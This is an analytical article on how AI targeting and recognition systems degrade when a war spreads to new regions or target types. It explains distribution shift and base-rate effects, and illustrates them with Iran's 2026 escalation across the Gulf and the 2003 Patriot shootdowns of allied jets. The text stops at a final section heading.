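# Targeting guidance for AI-enabled weapons when a war moves to new regions and new kinds of target

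## How targets are chosen, and what changes when a war moves

Targeting guidance consists of the orders, doctrine and rules of engagement that set out what a military force may attack, by what means, after which checks and on whose authority. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence for some of the work this guidance governs. Software finds objects in drone and satellite images, ranks possible targets and, in some weapons, guides them on their final approach to the target.

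Developers train and test such software on data from certain places, sensors and kinds of object, but a belligerent may widen the fighting to new countries, which strategists call horizontal escalation, or start attacking new kinds of target. Iran did both in 2026. A system that worked well in the first theatre then has to work in places and on kinds of object for which nobody has measured its accuracy. This is difficult partly because the targeting process relies on records that staffs build up region by region, and partly for statistical reasons.

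### From intelligence to attack

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a United States manual for operations involving several services, divides targeting into a cycle of six phases, some of which may overlap. In the first phase, the joint force commander states objectives and issues targeting guidance: priorities, criteria for identifying a target, the actions units may take against it, and who may approve it. In the second, analysts develop targets. They start with a whole system, such as an enemy's air defences, divide it into components (radar sites, missile sites, airfields) and work down to single targets and their elements, such as the runway or fuel store at one airfield. Planners match weapons to the targets in phase three, the commander decides and assigns forces in phase four, units plan and fly the missions in phase five, and analysts assess the results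 in phase six.

Most targets should go through this cycle before anyone attacks them, which doctrine calls deliberate targeting. It produces scheduled targets, which a unit attacks at a set time, and on-call targets, which have a planned attack but no set time. Before a target goes on the list, staff vet it by checking that the intelligence behind it is accurate and current. They also validate it by checking that an attack would fit the commander's guidance and the law.

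Dynamic targeting deals with targets that come up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. Some are already on a target list, though nobody planned to attack them in this round. Others are "unanticipated", meaning that nobody knew of them or expected them there, and they are on no list. Operations staff take all these targets through a shorter sequence inside phase five: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones, because planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets too. The two kinds of targeting differ in how much time is available. Allies use the same vocabulary. The Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* (2009 edition) dropped the older terms "planned" and "immediate" to match allied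 doctrine.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of intelligence to both categories, but they accept that staff may know a target of opportunity in less detail when the attack comes, because there is less time to study it. Some targets also stay recognisable only briefly. The manual uses the term "identifiable time" for the period before a threat becomes indistinguishable from the objects around it.

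Each geographic combatant command, the US headquarters responsible for one part of the world, keeps a database of targets in its own area, tied to the campaigns and contingencies it has planned for. The database draws on target folders, studies of enemy systems and country assessments. If a war spreads to a country that nobody planned for, the database will contain little about it. More of what the sensors pick up will be unanticipated, so staff will have to make more decisions through dynamic targeting. They will also need a no-strike list for the new country, naming the objects that forces must not attack. The manual does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from how the manual organizes the work. Software that can sort images faster than analysts is therefore most attractive when the analysts know least about the country.

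### Where AI enters

The label "AI" covers quite different tools. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that critics and officials should name the particular system they mean, because an objection to one kind often does not apply to another. Four uses of AI matter for targeting.

The most basic use of AI in targeting is recognition, in which a model trained on labelled examples picks out tanks, aircraft or soldiers in a sensor feed. A second use is fusion, which merges many sources into one picture. The American company Palantir says its MetaConstellation platform combines satellite, radar and acoustic data with ship-tracking signals and social media posts, and alerts users when a rule they have set applies. A third use, ranking, goes further. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes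 how software may suggest a person as a possible target because his daily movements correlate with those of people already under suspicion.

Finally, AI is used inside the weapon itself. Ukrainian firms sell "last mile" modules that guide a drone through the end of its flight if jamming cuts the link to its operator. A South Korean anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, can lock on to fixed targets without its operator in an emergency, using an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues point out that at ordinary film or computer frame rates this is 3.7 to 9.3 hours of footage, and they doubt that it is enough. The frame count alone is weak evidence either way, since well-chosen stills hold more variety than continuous film. It would be more useful to know which terrain, seasons and vehicles the frames show, because the army might take the missile to another country.

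These tools fall into two legal and practical categories. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets for the people who decide on the attack. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It need not contain AI, and some writers include landmines in this category. Blanchard and Bruun, in a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, place autonomous weapons only in the mission-execution phase of the targeting cycle. Decision-support systems can be used in nearly all of the cycle, from drawing up target lists to assessing the damage afterwards.

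Errors lead to harm differently in autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. With an autonomous weapon, people decide beforehand which kinds of object are targets, such as radars of a certain type within a certain area, and the weapon applies that decision to particular objects. If it mistakes a civilian object for a radar, it attacks unless something stops it. If the scene changes after activation, the decision may be out of date by the time the weapon acts on it. When a decision-support system misidentifies an object in the same way, harm follows only if a person believes the result and acts on it.

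That extra step is a safeguard when the person has the time and information to disagree. It weakens under automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. In the worst case that Blanchard and Bruun consider, the operator approves whatever the software recommends, and the decision-support system becomes in effect an autonomous weapon. Some systems can be switched between supporting a decision and making it. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages on its own.

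### Distribution shift

Both kinds of system rely on the assumption that the objects they encounter in use resemble those in their training and test data. Engineers therefore write down the conditions for which they have evidence that a system works. In civilian work on driverless cars and robots, these conditions are called the "operational design domain". The military equivalent is an operating envelope, which consists of the regions, conditions, sensors and target classes for which a force has tested and approved a system.

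*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the idea with a traffic-sign reader for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside its envelope, so no claim about the reader's safety covers it. A rare European sign lies inside the envelope, but the model may never have learned it if only a few training images showed it. A weapon's model can have the same gap for a target class that is inside its envelope but was scarce in the training data.

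Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. Here, *x* is what the sensor records and *y* is the correct label, either "valid target" or "not a target". Hodge and colleagues define the main forms of shift according to which probabilities involving *x* and *y* change and which stay the same.

In covariate shift, p(*x*) changes while p(*y* | *x*) does not, so the inputs look different but the correct label for any given input stays the same. Take a model that learned to find missile launchers in open desert and now has to find the same launchers in wooded hills. A careful analyst would still label every picture correctly, but the model estimated the link between picture and label only from desert pictures, and trees, shadow and wet soil make the new pictures look different. A worn or blurred camera can have the same effect even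 if the location hasn't changed.

Label shift is a change in p(*y*), how common each class is, while p(*x* | *y*), what members of each class look like, stays the same. Suppose one vehicle in ten along a front line is a valid target. The war then reaches a port city with the same kinds of military and civilian trucks but far more of the civilian ones, so a much smaller share of vehicles are valid targets. Hodge and colleagues also use the term for the arrival of a new class, which is a worse problem because the model has no correct label for it.

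In concept shift, p(*x*) stays the same but p(*y* | *x*) changes, so the same input now needs a different label. A building that was a militia's headquarters when analysts recorded it may since have become a clinic, with the same roof, walls and courtyard. Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine distinguishes a target's physical characteristics, such as shape, size and reflectivity, from its functional ones, meaning what it does and for whom. The U.S. Air Force notes that functional characteristics are hard to establish because people mostly cannot observe them directly and have to infer them. A model that works from overhead images has data only on physical characteristics. More images of the same kind will not help it detect the change, and neither will software that flags unfamiliar inputs, because the building looks the same as before. Only new intelligence about how people use the building will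 reveal the change, and the purpose of vetting is to obtain it.

A new order can also cause concept shift even when nothing on the ground changes. If a commander redefines a target class, the correct label for a given truck or person changes that day. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, give changed legal definitions and new uniforms as military examples, and add that a long war changes the surroundings a system was trained in even if the system never moves. Their short advocacy paper contains no measurements, so the examples show what may happen but not how often.

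In practice the forms occur together. A move to another country brings new terrain, a different mix of civilian traffic and buildings whose uses nobody has checked recently. It also changes the non-targets. If local lorries and farm machinery look more like military vehicles than the civilian vehicles in the training data did, false alarms rise even where the targets look the same.

An adversary can bring about any of these changes on purpose. Camouflage changes the images. Scattering a few launchers through heavy civilian traffic lowers the share of valid targets, and moving a command post means that the building the other side has on file is no longer one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reprint an account of a September 2003 strike in the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan. According to intelligence reports, fighters in the area afterwards had instructions to split into teams of two to five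 to avoid presenting a large target. Any software that recognised fighters partly by the size of their groups would have lost that cue. Engineers can estimate how often fog will occur and test for it, but an opponent picks the change that does the most damage and can pick another once the developers have retrained the model.

### Why the base rate matters

Testers usually report two error figures for a detector. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of valid targets that it flags. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of other objects that it flags by mistake. Neither answers the question that matters to someone about to approve an attack, which is how likely it is that a flagged object is a valid target. That figure is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends on a third quantity, the base rate *b*, the share of all observed objects that are valid targets. By Bayes' rule:

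PPV = (*d* × *b*) / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The top line counts correct flags, and the bottom line counts all flags. The figures in the following table are invented. Each row assumes the detector has examined 10,000 objects.

| Base rate | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Valid targets flagged | Other objects flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1% | 900 | 90 | about 91% |
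| 1% | 90% | 1% | 90 | 99 | about 48% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 9 | 100 | about 8% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 5% | 6 | 500 | about 1% |

In the first three rows, the detector finds nine in ten valid targets and wrongly flags one in a hundred other objects. When one object in ten is a valid target, about one flag in eleven is wrong, but when only one in a thousand is, about eleven flags in twelve are wrong. A system can therefore become unsafe in a new region even if its error rates stay the same. This is the effect of pure label shift, in which the proportions of the classes change but the members of each class look as they did before, so the model flags the same fraction of each.

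Overall accuracy, the share of all objects that the detector labels correctly, hides the problem. It rises from 98.1% in the first row to 99.0% in the third because almost all the objects are now non-targets, and the detector labels 99% of those correctly. At a base rate of 0.1%, with detection still at 90%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 non-targets to about one in 11,000 to bring the positive predictive value back to 91%.

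The fourth row adds the kind of accuracy loss that covariate shift can cause. Detection drops to 60%, false alarms rise to 5%, and about 500 of every 506 flags are wrong.

If an autonomous weapon engaged everything it flagged, most of those flags would lead to attacks on the wrong object. With decision support, a person reviews the flags before any attack. Suppose, again with invented figures, that reviewers approve every valid target and catch 95% of the false alarms. In the third row, they would approve 9 valid targets and 5 mistakes, so about 64% of approved targets would be valid. In the fourth row, they would approve 6 valid targets and 25 mistakes, so about 19% would be valid. To do even this well, reviewers would need information the model lacks, such as who has been using the building this month. Reviewers who only look at the same image again are likely to repeat many of the model's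 errors, and in a region where the target folders contain little, the image may be most of what they have.

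## Iran's widening of the war in 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by attacking 14 countries in the first six days, according to *Visualizing Iran's Escalation Strategy* (2026) by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). CSIS calls this spread to more countries horizontal escalation and separates it from vertical escalation, meaning attacks on a widening range of targets. Within 24 hours Iran was hitting civilian sites and infrastructure in Gulf states that were not fighting it, and within three days it had struck apartment buildings, hotels, airports, ports, energy plants and data centres.

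### Counts by country and kind of target

Iran's fire was heaviest at the start. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), a US-based conflict monitor, reported almost 100 strikes on 1 March, 53 the next day, and an average of 30 a day over the last three weeks of the month. Each counted strike can include several hits on the same place in a day. The United Arab Emirates took more fire than any other country, Israel included, and by late March it had intercepted at least 2,100 drones and missiles.

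ACLED's *The Gulf's critical infrastructure presents a lasting vulnerability for Iran to exploit* (2026) gives the most detailed breakdown of the attacks that Iran and the Iraqi groups it backs made on non-military sites in six Gulf states from 28 February to 30 July.

| Country | Energy | Airports and ports | Other commercial sites | Government and diplomatic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 18 | 16 | 14 | 1 | 49 |
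| Kuwait | 25 | 15 | 0 | 3 | 43 |
| Bahrain | 8 | 10 | 15 | 1 | 34 |
| Saudi Arabia | 22 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 27 |
| Qatar | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Oman | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| All six | 83 | 47 | 32 | 10 | 172 |

These 172 attacks make up about 18% of Iran's attacks on land in the six states. The rest were aimed at military targets or at targets that ACLED could not specify. Of the 172, 150 came before the ceasefire of 8 April, four came between then and 17 June, when Iran and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding, and 18 came afterwards. After the memorandum, Iran stopped attacking non-military sites in the Emirates, Qatar and Oman and concentrated on those in Kuwait and Bahrain. ACLED attributes this shift to the Emirates' more conciliatory policy and to Qatar's and Oman's work as mediators.

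More than 70% of the attacks in ACLED's count caused damage or fire. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, an analysis for the Middle East Institute (Soliman, 2026), reports that Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by 6 May, and that only 403 of them, about 5%, had struck anything. The rates differ because ACLED counts attacks on known sites, and a drone that defenders shoot down on the way often has no known destination.

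Reuters journalists separately counted at least 135 attacks on at least 84 infrastructure sites in seven countries, including Iraq. MarineLink republished the count in October in *Inside Iran's Precision Strikes on Port, Energy Infrastructure* (2026). At least 19 of the attacks were on the port of Fujairah in the United Arab Emirates, which lets oil exporters avoid the Strait of Hormuz.

After a lull of about two months, Iran resumed attacks on US facilities in Bahrain in mid-November and attacked a US air base in Kuwait on 18 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran widens Gulf attacks by targeting a U.S. air base in Kuwait* (2026). The National's *Iran attacks Kuwait in widening escalation* (2026) reported that the commander of Iran's army warned of a response "without geographic limits". Exame's *Ataques a navios no Estreito de Ormuz atingem maior nível* (2026) cites a British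 maritime security centre's count of shipping incidents: about ten a month until September, more than 30 in October, and at least 22 in November by the 22nd. On 21 November, an Iranian attack on a civilian industrial plant in Bahrain injured two people.

### Data centres and technology companies

In early March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres, in the Emirates and Bahrain. Soliman regards the strikes as deliberate and calls them the first military action to disrupt a major American technology company's services. He thinks Iran wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf's plans for AI infrastructure, and that it failed.

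Iranian media gave a military reason for such attacks. In March the Tasnim news agency, which has links to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, published a list of American companies' offices and infrastructure in the region. It warned that the scope of Iran's legitimate targets would expand as the conflict became an "infrastructure war", as quoted in Belshaw's *US Big Tech infrastructure as "legitimate targets"*. On 31 March the Guard Corps itself threatened 18 companies, calling American technology and AI firms "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets" in a statement quoted in bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). The Guard Corps described all 18 as American, but the full list in JOE includes two Emirati firms, G42 and Spire Solutions. It also includes companies far removed from targeting software,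 such as Tesla and JP Morgan.

The threat was to destroy company premises for each assassination in Iran, starting on the evening of 1 April. In late November, after the spring fighting, Mohsen Rezaei, head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, made a similar threat against US-owned data centres in the region if the United States struck again, according to AVDD's *Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, a roundup of press reports. The section on international law covers whether an attacker may lawfully treat a data centre as a military target.

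### The US and Israeli target list

The American list widened too, partly because the original targets ran out. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* estimates that US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours from a long-standing list kept by Central Command (CENTCOM), the US headquarters for the Middle East. Israel struck over 750 more. After day ten, the US pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. It fell partly because aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. CSIS also thinks planners were adding targets more slowly once they had used up the original list, because staff have to identify and validate each new target and prepare an attack package. By the fourth week, the two countries were working through what CSIS calls "an expanded target set".

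CSIS does not list what the expansion included. President Trump threatened Iran's power stations and desalination plants, and on 7 March Iran accused the United States of attacking a desalination plant on Qeshm Island. The next day Bahrain accused Iran of hitting a Bahraini desalination plant, according to CSIS's *Could Iran Disrupt the Gulf Countries' Desalinated Water Supplies?* Neither accusation proves a deliberate policy, but each side presented its attacks on infrastructure as a response to the other's.

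More countries joined the fighting over the summer. Kuwait and Bahrain attacked Iran in early July. At the end of July, Saudi Arabia, in coordination with CENTCOM, struck militias in Iraq that it blamed for drone attacks on its oil facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran-Backed Iraqi Militias Targeted Six Regional Countries with Drones* (2026). By November, a Saudi-led coalition was also bombing the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen.

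### What each side had to learn to recognise

Air defenders over several states had to distinguish missiles and drones from airliners, private aircraft and their own helicopters. The News points out that Iran's short-range weapons can reach Gulf targets within minutes, so defenders had little time. Gulf forces mostly used Patriots against missiles, and helicopters, aeroplanes and short-range ground weapons against drones. Friendly aircraft were therefore often close to the defenders' targets.

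Attacks came from Iraq and Yemen as well as Iran, so a defender could no longer rely on the direction of approach. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) considers it possible, though unconfirmed, that Iran also used missiles whose warheads can manoeuvre during descent. When a hostile drone arrives from an unexpected direction, recognition software faces covariate shift, because the drone looks different in the data but is still hostile.

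The ceasefire brought label shift, as hostile objects became rarer relative to harmless ones. In ACLED's figures, attacks on non-military sites fell from 150 in 40 days to four in 70 days, about a 65-fold drop in the daily rate. Meanwhile the Emirates restored flights and trade as relations with Iran improved, so more of what its radars detected was harmless. By Bayes' rule, if the error rates stay the same and the odds of meeting a hostile object fall 65-fold, so do the odds that an alarm is genuine. A detector that gave 20 genuine alarms for each false one in March would then give about three false alarms for each genuine one. The real drop was probably smaller, because Iran continued to attack military targets and ships during the truce. Even so, if a force kept its March settings through May, its alarms would have become much less reliable.

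Defenders also had to decide which objects were worth an interceptor. Gulf stocks of interceptors were running low, and ACLED mentions reports that the United States let some projectiles pass when they did not threaten its own forces. Soliman notes that the region's defences were not designed to treat large AI data centres as a main asset to protect. Suppose software recommends ignoring a drone because nothing on the protected list lies ahead of it. If a government then adds a data centre in the drone's path to that list, the correct recommendation for the same radar track becomes to intercept. This change in the correct output for the same input is called concept shift, and the remedy here is to update the list the software uses.

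On the attacking side, US and Israeli forces had to keep finding launch sites. *Iran is ending the dream of remote-controlled war*, an April commentary from CNA, describes how AI can search for hidden sites by changes in soil, heat, construction and vehicle traffic, and adds that short-range missiles on mobile launchers can survive constant surveillance. Israel said it had disabled 70% of Iran's ballistic missile launchers by day 16. If so, the search had become harder in two ways. Fewer launchers remained among roughly the same number of civilian trucks, which is label shift. The remaining launchers were probably also better hidden, so they would have looked less like the ones analysts had found earlier, which is covariate shift. A success rate from the first week would then overstate performance in the third.

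Industrial sites are difficult for a different reason, because their military value depends on what they make and for whom. Adding a type of factory or a power station to the permitted targets is another case of concept shift. If the model was never trained to distinguish that type of plant from neighbouring sites, the plant is also a new class.

Iran's own attacks show how much specialist knowledge such choices need. Reuters found that some of the equipment Iran struck was only a few metres across or lay under roofs, out of satellites' view, and that people outside the industry often would not know what it was for. Ryan Stevens, a former US Marine who had coordinated airstrikes, reviewed the findings and credited Iran with "precision, targeting expertise, and patience", but did not attribute the results to AI.

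According to a September CNN report recounted in Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, AI-generated intelligence led the United States to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The mistake was found only after US forces had moved to force an inspection. The account is third-hand and does not explain what the software got wrong, so it does not show whether unfamiliar cargo caused the error.

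### Retesting, retraining and restrictions

There appears to be no public account of any of these forces retesting or retraining an AI system, or of a commander restricting one, because the war had reached a new country or a new kind of target. This is only weak evidence that nobody did, since armed forces usually keep test results secret.

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force, describes the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, as the centre of the American effort. Brennan also cites reports that CENTCOM used a similar tool to help Saudi Arabia develop targets against the Houthis in Yemen, and mentions a new military AI task force with the Emirates. If the reports about Yemen are right, the same or similar tools moved to another theatre, but their accuracy there is not public.

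Outsiders would struggle to establish which sites Iran hit and which it meant to hit. American satellite companies restricted the supply of high-resolution images in March to protect US allies, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran targeted at least 25 US sites in Middle East during war*, and five Gulf states ban certain photographs of strike damage. The intended target is often in dispute. Gulf governments blamed damage on debris from intercepted weapons in at least 34 official statements. UA.News' *Iran and allies attacked at least 84 Gulf sites* reports that 14 experts and industry insiders told Reuters debris was unlikely to explain most of the damage to critical equipment. Anyone who wanted to retrain a system to predict Iran's next targets would first have to determine which damaged sites were intended targets, because only those would count as examples.

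### Strike volume and strategic success

Jessica Dorsey, who studies military AI and humanitarian law at Utrecht University, pointed out in Banker's *AI "държи изпити" на бойното поле в Иран* (2026) that US forces reported hitting about 2,000 targets in Iran in four days, while the coalition against Islamic State took six months to hit as many in Iraq and Syria. After 38 days, the US total in Iran was over 13,000.

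Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment, believes leaders mistook this output for progress. He told O'Connor (2026), in the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (26 November), that they had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He argued that targeting systems produce as many potential military targets as possible without assessing whether hitting them will achieve the aims of the war. Iran was still fighting in November, although CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had told the White House and the Pentagon in July that the list of targets there "had been mostly exhausted", according to sources cited by Axios (O'Connor, 2026).

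Cooper describes the results differently. According to Brennan, he claims that the United States met its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power beyond its borders. Another commander, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, credited AI with getting threat intelligence to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes, a benefit that does not depend on the number of targets struck.

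The fall in Iranian fire during March gives Cooper's claim some support. It is not conclusive, because Iran may have been saving weapons, and an analyst quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer wondered whether the cause was capacity or strategy. Iran's renewed attacks on Bahrain and Kuwait, and the record number of shipping incidents in October, show that it could still project power across the Gulf months after Cooper's 40 days. This supports Feldstein's point that the number of targets destroyed is a poor measure of success, but it does not show that AI made the outcome worse, because a slower campaign against the same targets might have ended no better.

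Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Without that check, he said, a force cannot tell whether its AI tools are making operations better or worse. The volume of strikes makes checking harder, because each new target adds work for the analysts who assess results, and the same analysts may be needed to vet the next list of targets.

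## Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft in Iraq, 2003

Gulf air defenders in 2026 had to distinguish missiles and drones from airliners and friendly aircraft. American Patriot crews faced much the same task during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and twice they shot down allied jets, killing three airmen. In a Patriot battery, a radar tracks objects in the air, a computer classifies them, and launchers fire interceptor missiles at those classified as threats.

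The US-led coalition used Patriot batteries in the 2003 war to stop tactical ballistic missiles, the short-range missiles that Iraq fired at troops and bases. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, notes that the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. However, crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

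Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that if the operator does nothing, Patriot holds fire in semi-automatic mode but fires in automatic mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had more than 35 years' experience with Patriot and other air defences.

### The Tornado

Early on 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. The pilot had just begun his descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft and killed both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's inquiry.

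Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an electronic reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

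Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have ruled the Tornado out as a target. In this system, a ground station sends a radio query and a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. The Tornado's encrypted IFF channel, Mode 4, had a fault. Ground crew had checked it before engine start and the navigator had checked his switches, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit did not display.

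All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted channel, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and the inquiry thought this might explain the missing codes. Without the equipment, the crew also lacked the wider picture of air traffic, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado.

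The crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and their IFF query got no answer. They had about one minute to decide. According to FlightGlobal, they were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but the same delay could have killed them if the missile had been real.

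CENTCOM attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot and its crew. The British account explains more, because the failed transponder was dangerous only when a descending jet could also meet Patriot's classification criteria.

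### The F/A-18

Commanders then added a safeguard. According to Hawley, batteries put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, less than two weeks after the first loss, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. UPI (2003) reported that the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, had listed avoiding Patriots among his top concerns in his last e-mail home.

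Two accounts of this accident differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives CENTCOM's version, in which one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

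In Hawley's version, radar interference had produced a false missile track. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the expected target and detected the F/A-18.

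The accounts conflict on whether the radars were tracking the jet and whether the command centre meant to fire. The Defense Science Board warns that there is often too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents. If Hawley is right, the standby rule failed because an order to prepare had the same effect as an order to shoot.

If CENTCOM is right, the operators gave too much weight to the agreement between batteries. If each battery mistook one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile and their errors were independent, both would make the mistake for only one aircraft in a million. But batteries that apply similar rules to similar radar data tend to misclassify the same flights, so the second battery's report adds much less evidence than it seems to.

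### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

In 30 days, about 60 Patriot fire units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board rounded this ratio to 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Patriot did the job it was built for very well. The Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and the missiles did no damage.

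The positive predictive value, the share of engagements aimed at real threats, looks worse. The crews engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so the share was 9 in 11, or 82%. The table shows how it would change with the rate of mistaken engagements if the batteries engaged all nine missiles. Only the fourth row uses the actual number of mistakes.

| Friendly sorties engaged by mistake | Mistaken engagements in 41,000 sorties | Positive predictive value |
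|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 69% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 82% |
| 1 in 450,000 | about 0.1 | 99% |

Nearly one engagement in five was against a friendly aircraft, even though the error rate was only one in 20,500 friendly flights. The system's designers had in mind a heavy missile attack, in which the same rate would hardly matter. With 1,000 missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, the expected number of mistakes would be about 0.05, and more than 99.9% of engagements would be against real missiles.

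Two accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and sorties are only a rough measure of exposure because some flights never came near a battery while others passed several. The Defense Science Board puts the possible observations of friendly aircraft by Patriot units in the millions, so the error rate per observation was much lower still.

By the same arithmetic, a missing IFF reply was weak evidence that an object was hostile. If one friendly flight in 100 had failed to answer (an invented figure), there would have been 410 silent friendly flights and nine missiles, so about 98% of silent objects would have been friendly. The Board says that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. Most of the evidence that an object was hostile therefore had to come from its speed, height and heading, and the criteria were too broad to use that evidence well.

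### Rules written for a different war

Patriot followed rules that engineers wrote, rather than learning from data, and some of those rules were older than the system itself. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that they had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, an American system that operated briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, where there is more traffic and it is easier to misidentify a track. Hawley calls Patriot's rules "brittle", meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

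When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. The guidance changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles left too little time for an operator to manage each step. Crews reported some near misses with friendly aircraft, but none led to a loss, and Hawley thinks this made the Army complacent. The losses of 2003 show that rules written by hand can also fail outside the conditions their designers expected.

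Machine learning changes how engineers can find and correct such a failure. British investigators could compare Patriot's written criteria with the Tornado's descent and identify which needed tightening. A neural network's criteria are spread across many learned parameters. Investigators could replay the flight with small changes to see what affects the result, but they might find no single criterion to correct. Retraining the network on this case could also change its results on other cases, so engineers would have to test it again.

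A learned classifier might also have done better. With enough recordings of friendly aircraft returning to Kuwaiti bases, it could have learned differences between descending jets and missiles that the broad written limits missed. Examples of enemy missiles would have been harder to get, since the whole war provided only nine ballistic missiles. Developers would have had to add simulations or recordings of missiles from elsewhere. The classifier could then have had the same weakness that the British inquiry found in the written criteria, which were based on missiles from around the world rather than on Iraq's in particular.

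### Why crews trusted the software

The inquiries also provide evidence of automation bias. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the Army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The training covered generic threats and included little on Iraq's own weapons or on false alarms. The Defense Science Board found that operators had learned to trust the software, and Hawley considers unwarranted reliance on automation a major contributor to both accidents.

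Long quiet watches made the problem worse. Major General Michael Vane, an Army air-defence commander, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people monitor automated systems poorly, notice faults late and lose the skills they would need to take over. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if a person sits at the controls.

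This evidence comes from two accidents, so it cannot show how often crews correctly overruled the computer. Hindsight may also have biased it, although Hawley had described the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper, and an Army investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

Over-reliance is only part of the explanation. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no Mode 1 codes and little contact with other units, so even a sceptical operator would have had little information to check the symbol on the screen against. Hawley also warns that crews who distrust the system and check every step could be overwhelmed in a mass attack.

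### What the Army and RAF changed

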